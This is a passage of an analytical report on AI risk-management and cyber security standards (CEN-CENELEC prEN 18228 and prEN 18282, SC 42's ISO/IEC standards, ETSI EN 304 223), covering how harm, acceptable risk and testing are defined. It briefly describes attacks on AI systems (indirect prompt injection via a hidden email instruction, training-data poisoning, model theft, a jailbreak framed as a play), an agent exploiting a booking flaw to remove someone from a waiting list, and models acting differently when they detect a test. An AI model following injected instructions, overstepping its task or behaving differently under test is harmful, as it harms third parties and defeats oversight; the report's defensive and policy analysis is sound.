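The drafters added fundamental rights to a definition of harm that originally covered injury and damage. According to the preview on iTeh Standards, an interference with these rights "does not require any material or immaterial detriment whatsoever". Someone who reads a stranger's personal data without permission interferes with her privacy even if she suffers no loss and never finds out. EU courts treat privacy in much the same way. An engineer who had worked only with physical injuries would be unlikely to write this unaided, so it is reasonable evidence that people who knew the law helped write the text. Under this definition, the rejected applicant's case counts even if nobody ever tells her why she failed.

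The draft defines severity as a measure of a hazard's "possible consequences". If interference with a right can have no consequences for the person, the provider has little to measure under this definition.

Annex C seems to be the drafters' answer. The contents list in DIN's *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows sections on who has a legal duty to respect a right, how far its protection extends, and how to assess the extent of an interference. The main text defines some of the concepts involved. An absolute right allows no interference under any circumstances, whereas a qualified right allows it under conditions set by law. Some rights bind only states, but others, such as protection from discrimination, can also bind private companies. It is difficult to see how any limit above zero could be acceptable for an absolute right.

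However, Annex C, the part of the draft that deals most directly with weighing rights, is informative. In a standard, this means that it offers guidance and imposes no requirements. A provider could follow every mandatory clause and barely read the annex.

A determined provider might use another gap. Suppose the hiring tool's mistakes were random and affected applicants regardless of sex or age. A qualified person who lost a job this way would feel wronged, but the provider could argue that the tool had not interfered with any right that binds a private company. On that reading, the rejection is not a harm under the draft, and the provider doesn't have to set a limit for it. The draft was plainly written with job applicants in mind, since it says that people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood can belong to a vulnerable group. But being vulnerable means a person is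 more exposed to harm, which isn't enough to make an unfair rejection count as a harm.

### Who is competent to judge

Clause 4.3, on the competence of personnel, takes up less than a page, and its wording is in the paid text. ISO 14971 has a clause with the same number and title. It requires people who manage risks to be competent through education, training, skills and experience and, where appropriate, to know the device, its use, the technology and the methods of risk management. If the drafters adapted that wording without adding to it, a provider would need people who understand AI engineering and risk management, but not necessarily anyone who understands fundamental rights or the research on dangerous behaviour in advanced models.

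The Commission's own review criteria may have discouraged a longer clause. As the Commission described it to the Ombudsman, the checklist its officials use for harmonised standards calls for requirements on a product's design and properties, not on a company's "competence or resources". This makes sense for a ladder, which is either strong enough or not, whoever designed it, but less sense for a risk clause that depends on somebody's judgement, since a poor judge can complete every form correctly. The Commission had promised to assess all the requested drafts before their enquiries, and clause 4.3 was still in the draft in May 2026, so officials may have accepted that Article 9 itself regulates a process.

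### Who sets the limit

Clause 4.4 covers risk acceptability criteria in about four pages. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) says in its scope that providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but that it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the medical device standard, has the same sentence with "manufacturers" in place of "providers". JTC 21 seems to have adopted that standard's approach to acceptable risk along with its structure.

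It is reasonable for the standard not to set a number, because no single figure could suit software for marking exams, ranking job applicants and assessing asylum claims alike. Medical devices, though, have many additional standards for particular products, and an independent body reviews the manufacturer's file for all but the simpler devices. The AI Act lets a provider of recruitment software assess its own conformity, so the same freedom comes with fewer checks.

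The draft makes management responsible for the policy on establishing the criteria, and the provider's staff then set limits for individual risks and for the overall residual risk. Consulting the people affected could balance the company's interest in a loose limit. The draft defines consultation and notes that it is useful when a provider defines its criteria. It also defines "proxies", such as advocacy groups, who can speak for people likely to suffer harm. The most important gap in the free preview is that it doesn't show whether clause 4.4 requires the provider to consult affected people or their proxies.

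The Commission's checklist also requires a standard to be clear enough to leave "no room for arbitrary choices". A clause that lets each provider choose its own limit is hard to reconcile with that requirement, unless the paid text narrows the choice considerably.

### A hiring tool with two limits

The limit a provider chooses can decide whether it may sell a tool. In an invented example, a hiring tool used on 10,000 applicants would wrongly reject 100 more of them, or an extra 1 per cent, than the recruiters it replaced. A provider that has set its limit at 0.5 per cent must reduce the risk before selling the tool, while one that has set it at 2 per cent can sell the same tool unchanged. The stricter provider is also at a disadvantage, because it has to pay for more engineering while its competitor can start selling.

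Both limits are numbers that an auditor can check, so the word "objective" does not rule out the higher one. The draft defines objective evidence as data that supports the existence or truth of something, and a one-page annex covers such evidence for acceptability criteria. Data can show how often human recruiters make the same mistake, but not that 200 unfair rejections are acceptable.

The definition of acceptable risk is more promising, because it refers to what people accept "based on the current values of society". A provider that took this seriously could not rely on its commercial judgment alone. But the definition does not specify what society accepts, and most people have never thought about a tolerable error rate for hiring software. A provider could argue that people already accept mistakes from human recruiters, and a trade union could reply that they do so only because those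 mistakes can't be avoided.

Under the draft, the provider must also take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A 2 per cent limit would be difficult to defend if rival tools wrongly reject only 0.3 per cent, but the same principle would support that lax limit if the whole industry is at 2 per cent. The principle therefore protects applicants only against a provider that lags behind the market.

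Discrimination law might help where the draft doesn't. Suppose the 100 people are the applicants with career breaks from the earlier case. The tool has wrongly rejected 1 per cent of all applicants but 10 per cent of those with a break, most of whom may be women. It meets the 2 per cent limit if the provider counts all applicants, but far exceeds both limits if the provider counts only those with career breaks. A court could find indirect discrimination whatever limit the provider had written down. Clause 4.4 would need to specify which group a provider must measure against, because that choice can matter more than the limit itself.

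The clearest obstacle is Article 9(5) of the Act, which requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. If two weeks of retraining would bring the extra rejections down to 0.3 per cent, the provider seems obliged to do it, even if the tool already meets its limit. Whether prEN 18228 requires the same depends on whether its risk control clause applies to risks that have already passed evaluation. In ISO 14971, the risk control clause does not apply to such risks, so a manufacturer may leave them as they are.

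This has caused trouble before with ISO 14971, whose 2012 European edition carried annexes warning manufacturers that the standard appeared to let them choose their own threshold, whereas EU law required them to reduce all risks as far as possible. If JTC 21 has copied that rule as well, a provider with a 2 per cent limit could follow the standard fully and still fail to meet the Act's requirements.

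## How does the ISO/IEC committee on AI judge risk?

SC 42, the international committee whose risk guidance JTC 21 declined to build on, mostly leaves organisations to judge the risks of their own AI. Its standards describe how to assess those risks, and each organisation then decides what level of risk to accept. prEN 18228 also lets the provider set the limit on acceptable risk but, unlike SC 42's standards, specifies whose harm counts.

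### From a proposal to a standard

SC 42 divides its work by subject, and none of its groups is devoted to risk. Its own working groups cover foundational standards (such as vocabulary), data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational methods. It shares other groups with neighbouring committees, including one on testing AI systems, run with the ISO and IEC software engineering committee. The trustworthiness group produced the guidance on risk management, the foundational group produced the management system standard, and the shared testing group handles the testing of language models, so someone who studies dangerous behaviour in AI models would have to follow all three.

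A new project begins with an outline and a form that nominates an editor, so the countries know from the start who will edit the draft. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the record of a meeting in France that October, contains six requests to put a new project to the national bodies in a twelve-week ballot. The United Kingdom and the United States each objected to four of the six requests. Germany and the United Kingdom objected to a template for documenting the ethical implications of an AI application. SC 42 approved all six requests, and the record gives no reasons for the objections.

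If enough countries support the project, the editor and the group's experts prepare a text, much as they do in JTC 21. The national bodies then study a committee draft. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text goes out as a draft International Standard. At least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote must approve it, according to an August bulletin from ISO (2026). A final confirmation vote has the same threshold.

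At its October 2024 meeting, the committee re-appointed editors to 27 posts. Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom had four each, China and India had two each, and no African or Latin American country had any. The record gives each editor's country but not their employer. In People's Daily's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the Chinese market regulator describes a much larger role for China, and its count of 78 includes 29 foundational standards. That count isn't limited to SC 42, and the article doesn't define "leading", so it doesn't contradict the committee's record.

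### India's list of experts

The public seldom learns who employs the experts on a standards committee, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* gives most of its experts' employers. It also lists the projects the experts had offered to work on and whether they had answered the Bureau's latest enquiry. The Bureau, India's national standards body, drew up the list in mid-2024 to find out which of its experts were still active.

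The list also shows that people seeking nomination to a particular working group apply to India's mirror committee and must specify which projects they will contribute to. The mirror committee can hold back an application until they do. The Bureau proposed removing people from any group for which they had stopped replying.

The 41 people on the list divide as follows. The right-hand column counts only those the Bureau had marked as silent in every group they joined.

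| Employer | Experts | Silent in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 15 | 6 |
| Universities and colleges | 5 | 1 |
| Government bodies | 5 | 4 |
| One non-profit that applies AI to social problems | 4 | 4 |
| An industry association | 2 | 2 |
| None (personal capacity) | 4 | 2 |
| Not stated or unclear | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 19 |

Five of the 41 had joined or applied too recently to have stopped responding. Of the other 36, slightly more than half had stopped. Some of them may have replied before the Bureau's August deadline, and at least one had changed jobs. Still, counting the members of this delegation would have given a very poor idea of who was doing the work.

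Leaving out the silent experts raises companies' share only slightly, from 37 to 41 per cent. But the non-profit and the industry association disappear, and the only government expert left works for the Bureau itself. With numbers this small, a few busy people could account for the pattern. It is also what one would expect if people stay active mainly when their employer pays for their time.

Six of the 15 company experts worked for the Indian arms of foreign groups or networks, such as Intel and Samsung. The rules allow a multinational to have staff in several delegations, as they do in Europe.

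Interest was strongest where India had proposed its own project, as in the group on testing, where seven of the nine registered experts were still responding. Five people had offered to work on SC 42's guidance on societal and ethical concerns, but the Bureau recorded only two as contributing, both from large IT services companies. They may have been well qualified, but the list doesn't include anyone's experience with risk. India is also only one of SC 42's members.

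### Two standards on managing risk

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, is guidance and contains no requirements. It takes the general method of ISO 31000 and adds notes about AI at each step. An organisation describes its situation and sets criteria for the risks it will accept. It then identifies the risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, compares them with the criteria, and decides what to do about those that exceed the criteria. Annexes list objectives that AI can endanger, such as fairness, privacy and safety, and typical sources of risk, such as poor training data or a degree of automation that gives people little chance to intervene. The guidance recommends assessing consequences for individuals and for society separately from consequences for the business, but the organisation decides how much weight to give the consequences for individuals and society.

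ISO/IEC 42001, from the same year, does contain requirements, and an outside auditor can certify a company against them. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must set risk criteria, assess its risks, choose measures to address them, and compare those measures with 38 controls in an annex, giving a reason for any control it leaves out. It must also assess what its AI could do to individuals, groups and societies, and consider the results in its risk assessment. People whose work affects the AI must be competent, but the company decides what competence they need.

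Suppose a travel insurer uses a chatbot to tell customers what their policies cover, and in tests it wrongly tells 3 customers in 1,000 that they can claim for a cancelled trip. The insurer would record in its impact assessment that a family could lose several thousand euros this way. In its risk assessment, it might still rate the risk acceptable because few customers complain and settling with them is cheap. If management approved the criteria for acceptable risk and staff followed them, an auditor would have little reason to refuse a certificate. Another insurer could judge the same error rate unacceptable, spend a year fixing it, and get the same certificate.

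Going through the steps still has some value, because a company that has never listed the risks of its AI will probably find a few it didn't know about. A customer who sees the certificate, though, learns that the insurer has a procedure but very little about how often the chatbot is wrong.

### Why the European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission assessed whether ISO/IEC 42001 was suitable for the quality management duty in Article 17 of the AI Act. Adopting the standard would have saved JTC 21 a good deal of work, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the overall aim of the management system. SC 42 ties risk to an organisation's objectives, while the Act ties it to harm.

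Article 17 and ISO/IEC 42001 both require policies, responsibilities, records and reviews, but their aims differ. The system required by Article 17 is meant to ensure that a provider complies with the Act. It must include thirteen things, among them a strategy for regulatory compliance and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 builds a system to pursue its own AI policy, and legal duties are one of several matters it must take into account. The travel insurer could make compliance with the Act one of its objectives and design the whole system around it, but it could also choose narrower objectives and still be certified.

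The Commission's reply gives this conclusion without a clause-by-clause comparison, so it is hard to judge how much of ISO/IEC 42001 could have been kept with amendments. The people who wrote the standard had a different purpose and finished before the Act did, so the finding does not reflect on their competence. For companies, the result is some duplication, because a provider of high-risk AI that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gets no presumption of conformity from it and may have to apply the European standard, EN 18286, as well.

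### Fifty interviews about fairness

Committee papers record the results of votes but not how participants see the work. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, draws on 50 interviews with people who write AI standards, people in competing bodies such as industry consortia, and people who use standards in companies and governments. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this variety because standards writers have an interest in producing more standards. To some of them, one interviewee said, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". An ISO grant helped pay for the research.

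The two researchers used fairness in large language models as their test case. Specialists know a fair amount about bias in software that sorts people into groups. If a hiring tool picks 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, anyone can compare the rates. A language model produces text, so there may be no rate to compare. It might write references that call men brilliant and women diligent, in thousands of conversations across hundreds of companies' products. SC 42 already had a technical specification on treating unwanted bias, but had not written it specifically for language models.

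The interviewees said that few companies use the international AI standards, although more are starting to adopt ISO/IEC 42001. Industry consortia and government safety institutes publish guidance that serves much the same purpose, and people felt overwhelmed by the choice. A law can push companies towards a standard, as the AI Act does. Certification could also help, but a language model's certificate may soon lose its value because the model keeps changing. Certifying the organisation avoids that problem, but the certificate then doesn't cover the model itself.

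Many of the interviewees also doubted that standards bodies are equipped to handle questions of value. Members have to put their disagreements in technical terms, and one participant said that discussion tends to focus on proper procedure instead of the ethical question. An SC 42 report on bias, for example, treats it as a special case of inaccuracy. National laws on discrimination also conflict. American regulators use a "four-fifths" rule of thumb, under which a group's selection rate may indicate discrimination if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50 per cent of men, it would be flagged for selecting fewer than 40 per cent of women. One interviewee said that a standard built on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom, presumably because British law sets no acceptable gap between groups.

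The interview findings on participation match much of the evidence from Europe and India. SC 42 had 45 participating and 25 observing countries, and one person called AI the most diverse standards work they had ever joined. But civil society, small firms and countries of the Global South were short of time and money. One participant estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Another compared people whom Big Tech pays to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Some interviewees also described companies placing experts in several national committees at once, as Corporate Europe Observatory's sources alleged about JTC 21. This could matter more in SC 42 because every country's vote has the same weight there.

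Interviewees said that members from the Global South often abstained. Brazil is the one clear example in the October 2024 record, abstaining on all six requests for new projects. But Luxembourg abstained on three, so a lack of resources doesn't explain every abstention.

Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other firms that build the most advanced models were also largely absent. Makers of network equipment have to agree on standards or their products will not connect, but a language model works without one, so its developer has less reason to spend years learning the procedures.

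The last difficulty is speed, since an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months. Faster routes exist, including one in which an outside organisation submits a finished specification for approval, but they involve less scrutiny and make it easier for a company to get its own text adopted. Wider participation also slowed the work, because people who could attend only occasionally reopened questions that the group had almost settled.

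Roberts and Ziosi use words such as "many" and "multiple", rather than numbers, to report how often interviewees raised a point. Their interviews are therefore good evidence that these problems exist but weaker evidence of how common each one is. They also caution that fairness is a single case and cannot represent all of advanced AI.

### Who should write rules for the newest problems

Based on these interviews, Roberts and Ziosi propose that bodies such as SC 42 standardise well-established matters, mainly procedures and management practices. Industry consortia and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models) would write the detailed specifications for new technical problems. For instance, SC 42's standard might require a company to evaluate its model before release, and a consortium or institute would supply the tests in a separate document.

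They considered two other options. The first was for newer bodies to replace the old ones entirely, as when the IETF beat ISO to the standards for the internet. They rejected this because companies needed shared internet protocols for their own business but have much weaker reasons to agree on strict rules against harming others. The second was for ISO to use its fast procedures more. They thought this would still be too slow and would weaken the consensus that gives ISO standards their authority.

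The proposal recognizes the committees' limits, and a panel that meets twice a year is poorly placed to design a test for a capability discovered last month. But procedure is hard to separate from technical detail. People interviewed for the paper thought standards bodies were uncomfortable with questions of value, and many of those questions arise in the detail, such as which harmful requests a test includes and how many bad answers a model may give before it fails. If SC 42 writes "evaluate the model" and a consortium writes the rest, the consortium makes the decisions about harm. SC 42 has many faults as a representative body, but it does give Brazil and India a vote, whereas a consortium's funders may include the companies whose models it tests. Safety institutes answer to governments, which partly addresses the problem, but only for countries that have an institute.

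A standard that relies on a partner's test must either name a fixed version, which will go out of date, or accept whatever the partner publishes next. If it accepts new versions automatically, the partner can change what the standard requires without any country voting on it.

Waiting also has drawbacks. By the time a matter is well established, companies have already settled it, and the committee may have little left to do except write down their practices. *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (Galvez, 2026) reports that officials in Singapore want standards earlier for a related reason, warning that standards have to keep pace with rapid technological change. A committee that avoids new problems also gives the people who study them no reason to join, which would leave it less able to judge whether a partner's specification is good.

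This suggests that SC 42 would need to make some decisions itself, such as what a test must be able to detect, even if others design the test. It does not show that the committee could do the detailed work better.

### Testing language models

SC 42 is working on ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, which covers two methods of testing generative AI systems that take text and produce text. A benchmark scores answers to a fixed set of prompts so that people can compare models. In red teaming, people or other models look for ways to make the system misbehave. A benchmark might show that a chatbot refuses 98 per cent of requests for help with fraud, and a red team might then find that it helps every time the request is written as a scene for a play.

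Singapore proposed the project. The text builds on testing tools and guides that Singapore had already written for its own companies, according to *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG. The text will be a technical specification, which ISO uses where experts have not yet reached full technical consensus.

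The editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, according to his profile on the AI Standards Hub. He also shares the lead on prEN 18228 and, according to FS Club, leads a preliminary SC 42 project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications. A small non-profit can evidently reach the most influential posts in both committees. One person holding all three roles may also mean that few people have both an interest in AI safety and the patience for standards work, and it makes these texts rather dependent on his time.

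MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium that develops AI benchmarks, contributes as a liaison organisation. SC 42 approved the liaison in October 2024 and appointed five people to represent MLCommons, one of them provisionally. MLCommons says that it is contributing to Part 8 and to guidance on applying ISO/IEC 42001, and that Parts 2 and 3 of the same testing series cite its benchmarks as examples. Part 2 has been published, and BSI's *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2:2025* (2025) describes how testers choose their tests based on a system's risks. A risk that nobody has listed may therefore go untested. ANSI, the American standards body, still listed Part 3 as a final draft in its catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC FDIS DTS 42119-3.2:2026* (2026).

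The consortium has practical experience that few committee members can match. It also gains standing whenever a standard cites its benchmarks. Its safety benchmark sorts bad answers into twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, privacy and poor medical or financial advice. These hazards matter a great deal to ordinary users, but none of the categories covers a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

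Safety institutes have influenced at least the project's written proposal, which BSI, the British standards body, published for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence*. The proposal cites the institutes' practice of combining red teaming with benchmarks, their joint testing exercises of November 2024 and February 2025, and a red-teaming guide from Japan's institute. These citations do not show that anyone from an institute helps with the drafting, and Roberts and Ziosi thought the institutes' ties with standards bodies appeared weak.

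The proposal excludes attacks that corrupt a model's training data or reconstruct information from inside the model. It also rules out specific figures, such as a minimum number of prompts. This second exclusion matters a great deal because two testers could both honestly report finding nothing after running very different numbers of prompts. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind. A tester who tries 100 independent prompts has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answer (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). With 3,000 prompts, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

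The final text may require testers to document how many prompts they used, since documentation is within its scope, and an expert reader could then tell the two reports apart. A fixed minimum number of prompts would have been crude. The drafters could instead require enough prompts to detect failures above a certain rate, but then someone would have to decide how often a dangerous answer is tolerable.

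Progress has been slow compared with the pace of the technology. The ballot on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page, ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. Work began on 12 September 2025, according to the German project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, which still listed the project as an approved work item in July 2026. ISO lists the project at stage 20.00, the start of drafting, and a working group draft exists. If the project takes ISO's usual 18 to 36 months, ISO will publish it between March 2027 and September 2028.

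Singapore has already issued its own guide to testing AI agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks for a user. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority, one of the agencies behind the ISO proposal, published the guide on 14 October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that testers should examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. The authority's chief executive gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove someone else from a waiting list. If that agent then told its user, politely and truthfully, that a place had come free, it could pass a test that checked only its text answers.

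## What does ETSI count as an AI risk?

ETSI's main AI security standard deals with attackers who corrupt a model's training data, steal the model or trick it into leaking private records. It covers little of the harm an AI system causes when nobody is attacking it. ETSI took this scope and most of the wording from the British government.

### Members instead of countries

Organisations, including civil society groups, join ETSI directly, so people who attend its meetings register as representatives of the member that sent them. An Ericsson engineer is therefore listed under Ericsson, whereas JTC 21's list would show only which national body had appointed her. Although ETSI weights its members' votes, its technical report mapping its work to the AI Act describes consensus as the normal way its groups decide (ETSI, 2025).

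About fifteen ETSI groups work on AI. In *European standardization in flux*, the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge counted 56 AI standards that ETSI had published or was developing in November 2025, mostly on telecoms, networks and cyber security. The Securing Artificial Intelligence committee writes the ones on AI security. Its baseline standard names the committee but no individual drafters. An earlier white paper, *ETSI activities in the field of AI* by Mueck, Forbes and colleagues, gives some idea of who does AI work at ETSI more generally. Employees of Intel, Huawei, NEC, Ericsson and John Deere wrote it with several consultants.

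### From a British code to a European standard

The committee's baseline standard, EN 304 223, went through five versions in two years.

| Date | Text | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI development | The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), with its American counterpart |
| May 2024 | Draft code of practice, 12 principles | The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, from the guidelines |
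| January 2025 | Final code, 13 principles | The same department, after a consultation |
| April 2025 | Technical specification TS 104 223 | ETSI's committee, from the code |
| December 2025 | European Standard EN 304 223 | The same committee, with approval by national bodies |

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) and ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) have the same thirteen principles, and most provisions match almost word for word. ETSI's mapping report confirms that the specification came from the British code, so British officials had already made nearly all the choices about risk. ETSI changed "your AI system" to "the AI system", removed "UK" before "consumers" and added notes on how the roles in the specification correspond to those in the AI Act.

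They did ask for other people's opinions, and received 123 responses, 68 per cent of them from organisations, according to the UK government's *Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). Of the individuals, 44 per cent worked in cyber security or IT and 20 per cent were academics. The overview of respondents has no separate figure for safety researchers. Respondents also wanted practical guidance, so the department commissioned some from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. He also co-leads a widely used list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models, as the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) notes. Officials from the department and the NCSC reviewed each draft of his guide.

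The government chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. In this case, ETSI completed the technical specification on 15 April 2025, less than eleven weeks after the code came out. National bodies voted on the European Standard between September and December, and had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

### The attacks it covers

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses an AI assistant to read patients' emails and draft replies. Under EN 304 223, the company that built the assistant is a developer and the pharmacy chain is a system operator. The standard sets requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should") for each.

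An attacker could poison the training data, for example by planting false dosages on web pages the developer is likely to copy. Developers tend to discover the poisoning only after training, if at all, so the standard relies heavily on record-keeping. The developer must document where its public training data came from and how it used the data. The standard also recommends recording each page's address and the date of copying, so the developer can later check whether a reported attack affected its data.

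Someone could also steal the model, either by copying its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by sending it enough questions to build an imitation from its answers. The developer must control access, give confidential weights "proportionate protections" and guard the connection that customers use, for instance by limiting how many questions they can send. ETSI recommends, but does not require, checking whether a user could reconstruct the model from its answers.

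The third attack requires no access to the model. A stranger sends the pharmacy an email with a hidden instruction, written in white on a white background, to send back other patients' prescriptions. The assistant may follow it, because it processes the patient's question and the hidden instruction as the same kind of text. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. EN 304 223 names it in the introduction and addresses it through general provisions. The companies must check and clean inputs, and must give the assistant only the permissions it needs on other systems. The second measure is more reliable, because an assistant that cannot open other patients' files cannot leak them, even if it tries to follow the hidden instruction.

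These provisions are clearly expert, but the standard lets the company decide how much protection is enough, much as SC 42's standards do. The pharmacy must choose its controls based on "a range of considerations", including their cost, and in line with its "corporate risk tolerance". That provision gives patients no say in whether a small chance of leaking their prescriptions is tolerable. Data protection law may well require more of the pharmacy, and the standard includes a reminder that such duties can apply.

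### Harm without an attacker

If the assistant misreads a prescription and tells a patient to take two tablets instead of one, the standard mostly doesn't cover the error, because nobody attacked the assistant. The British government chose this scope deliberately. A footnote in its consultation response limits the work to protecting AI systems from attack and leaves safety and other "wider issues" to other parts of government.

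The same footnote excludes cyber security risks that come from AI, so the code was not meant to deal with an AI agent that breaks into another company's network.

Some provisions would still help the patient a little. The assistant must withstand "unexpected inputs and AI system failure", and the pharmacy must tell users about its limitations and how it could fail. The standard also recommends checking the logs for unexpected behaviour. But no provision requires anyone to estimate how often the assistant gives a wrong dose, or to set an acceptable error rate. A hiring tool that marked down applicants with career breaks could also meet every requirement, as long as outsiders could not tamper with it.

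The standard's wording may also leave out some of the people AI systems harm. Some respondents to the British consultation had pointed out that "end-user" excluded people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it. The government added a category called "affected entities", and ETSI kept it. But the definition covers people and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, it excludes a job applicant rejected on the basis of an AI tool's output, because the decision affects her directly. If only the employer uses the tool, she isn't an end-user either.

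This may just be a slip in the wording, and it has little effect because affected entities appear in only one provision, which recommends supporting them after a cyber security incident. Still, the definition got through the department's revision, ETSI's committee and a vote of national bodies. Reviewers used to thinking about the people a system harms would probably have noticed the wording.

### JTC 21's draft on the same subject

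JTC 21 is writing its own cyber security standard for AI, prEN 18282. JTC 21's Working Group 5 drafted the text, and the public enquiry opened in May 2026, about five months after EN 304 223 came out. ETSI's experts can attend related JTC 21 meetings under an agreement between the two bodies.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted by | ETSI's committee, from a British government code | JTC 21's Working Group 5 |
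| Applies to | AI models and systems generally | High-risk AI systems, though others can use it |
| Harm without an attacker | Mostly outside | Left to other European standards |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | None | Presumption of conformity, if the Commission cites it |
| Price | Free | From €149.80 for the German edition of the draft |

The last two rows come from national bodies. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is the Estonian catalogue entry for ETSI's standard, and it lists "None" under directives or regulations. The price comes from DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026).

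BSI's page on the proposal for prEN 18282 traces its list of attacks to the Commission's draft request and the text of the AI Act, which names data poisoning, model poisoning, inputs that cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each of these, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem, followed by requirements for testing. A company would probably find this more specific than ETSI's principles. Threats to generative AI, which includes the pharmacy's assistant, get about a page.

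The draft defines cyber security in terms of "malicious third parties", so its scope is much the same as that of ETSI's standard. But its drafters wrote it as part of a set. It has no separate risk management system, and a provider is meant to feed the results into its overall risk management process, where prEN 18228 covers harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. If JTC 21 finishes the whole set, a provider of high-risk AI will have a process for dealing with the wrong dose. A company that follows only EN 304 223 has no companion text that covers such harm.

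This draft also contains the two meanings of risk that cause trouble elsewhere. It adopts the Act's definition of risk, but separately defines cyber security risk in terms of loss or disruption from an incident, with a note that threats can "cause harm to an organization". The introduction mentions harm to people's safety, health and rights, but a security specialist working mainly from the cyber security definition could still rate a leak by the harm to the pharmacy.

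### Why the Commission left ETSI out

The Commission originally planned to involve all three European standards organisations in the AI Act. But the French news site ActuIA reported that the Commission's draft request of 5 December 2022 was addressed only to CEN and CENELEC, which could consult ETSI on matters such as security. The 2023 and 2025 requests kept this arrangement.

ActuIA linked the decision to the Commission's complaints that ETSI was open to influence from outside Europe and had been slow to reform. Hennessy and Mügge, citing a press report, also describe the decision as a deliberate demotion. Neither source quotes the Commission giving this as its reason for the AI request, so the motive is unconfirmed.

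The European Commission complained in its February 2022 strategy that in ETSI "some multinationals have acquired more votes" than the bodies that represent all stakeholders. According to European Business Review, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible, cited as an example ETSI's rejection of a request to include Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, in smartphones.

Industry groups objected. Bitkom's *Standardisation Request AI*, from the German digital industry association, warned of "very negative consequences" for European companies adopting AI. ITIF's *How the EU Is Using Technology Standards as a Protectionist Tool* (2022), from an American think tank, called the fears of foreign influence unfounded and noted that ETSI considered them hypothetical. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), another trade association, attributed part of ETSI's success to direct participation. Bitkom and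 DIGITALEUROPE represent companies that benefit from having their own seats, but they are right that CEN's system doesn't keep large companies out either.

The voting problem should have become less important after an EU amendment of December 2022 reserved decisions on requested standards for national bodies and ETSI changed its rules to comply. Mavrona (2025), in *ETSI Conference*, reports that the Commission has since asked ETSI for standards under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, so the Commission has no general objection to ETSI. By the time the Commission replaced the AI request in 2025, JTC 21 had been working on the standards for two years, and moving the security part to ETSI would have caused more delay. That may explain why the arrangement lasted, whatever the original motive.

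The recorded complaints are about who had votes, not whether ETSI's engineers misjudged AI risks, so the exclusion is poor evidence about the engineers' competence.

### Does ETSI keep to what it knows?

ETSI could be seen as a model for the other bodies because its security specialists wrote about security and left the rest to others. EN 304 223 largely supports this view, although the British government deserves the credit for the standard's scope.

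ETSI's other work supports it less well. In January 2026, ETSI (2026) announced a specification for continuously checking whether an AI system still meets its requirements, including those on "quality, safety, security, transparency and governance". It also planned a report on deepfakes, misinformation and copyright, according to IoT Insider. Drafters may not need to know which error rate is safe to write a method for running checks, but somebody has to choose what the checks measure, and a security background is not enough for that.

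In the mapping report, ETSI offers its catalogue of cyber security controls and its method for analysing threats for the Act's article on risk management. For the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, it points to the same kind of method, which it says addresses "harm in abstract terms" and encourages users to consider people's rights. This would not help the pharmacy's patient much, because a threat analysis starts from what an attacker could do, and the wrong dose involves no attacker.

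ETSI is more careful elsewhere in the report. It warns that following a listed document does not fully assure compliance with the corresponding article. On human oversight, it acknowledges that the Act may make some autonomous systems hard to sell, and says the use of functional safety methods for AI is still being studied. Functional safety is the engineering discipline that deals with equipment failing without being attacked, so ETSI would need it to cover the wrong dose.

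In June 2026, *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap* (Preiss and Newman, 2026) reported that ETSI's head, Jan Ellsberger, wanted ETSI to play a larger part in AI standards. The committee has the right people for more work on attacks, but it would need to recruit for work on unfair or unsafe decisions.

### When buyers read "secure" as "safe"

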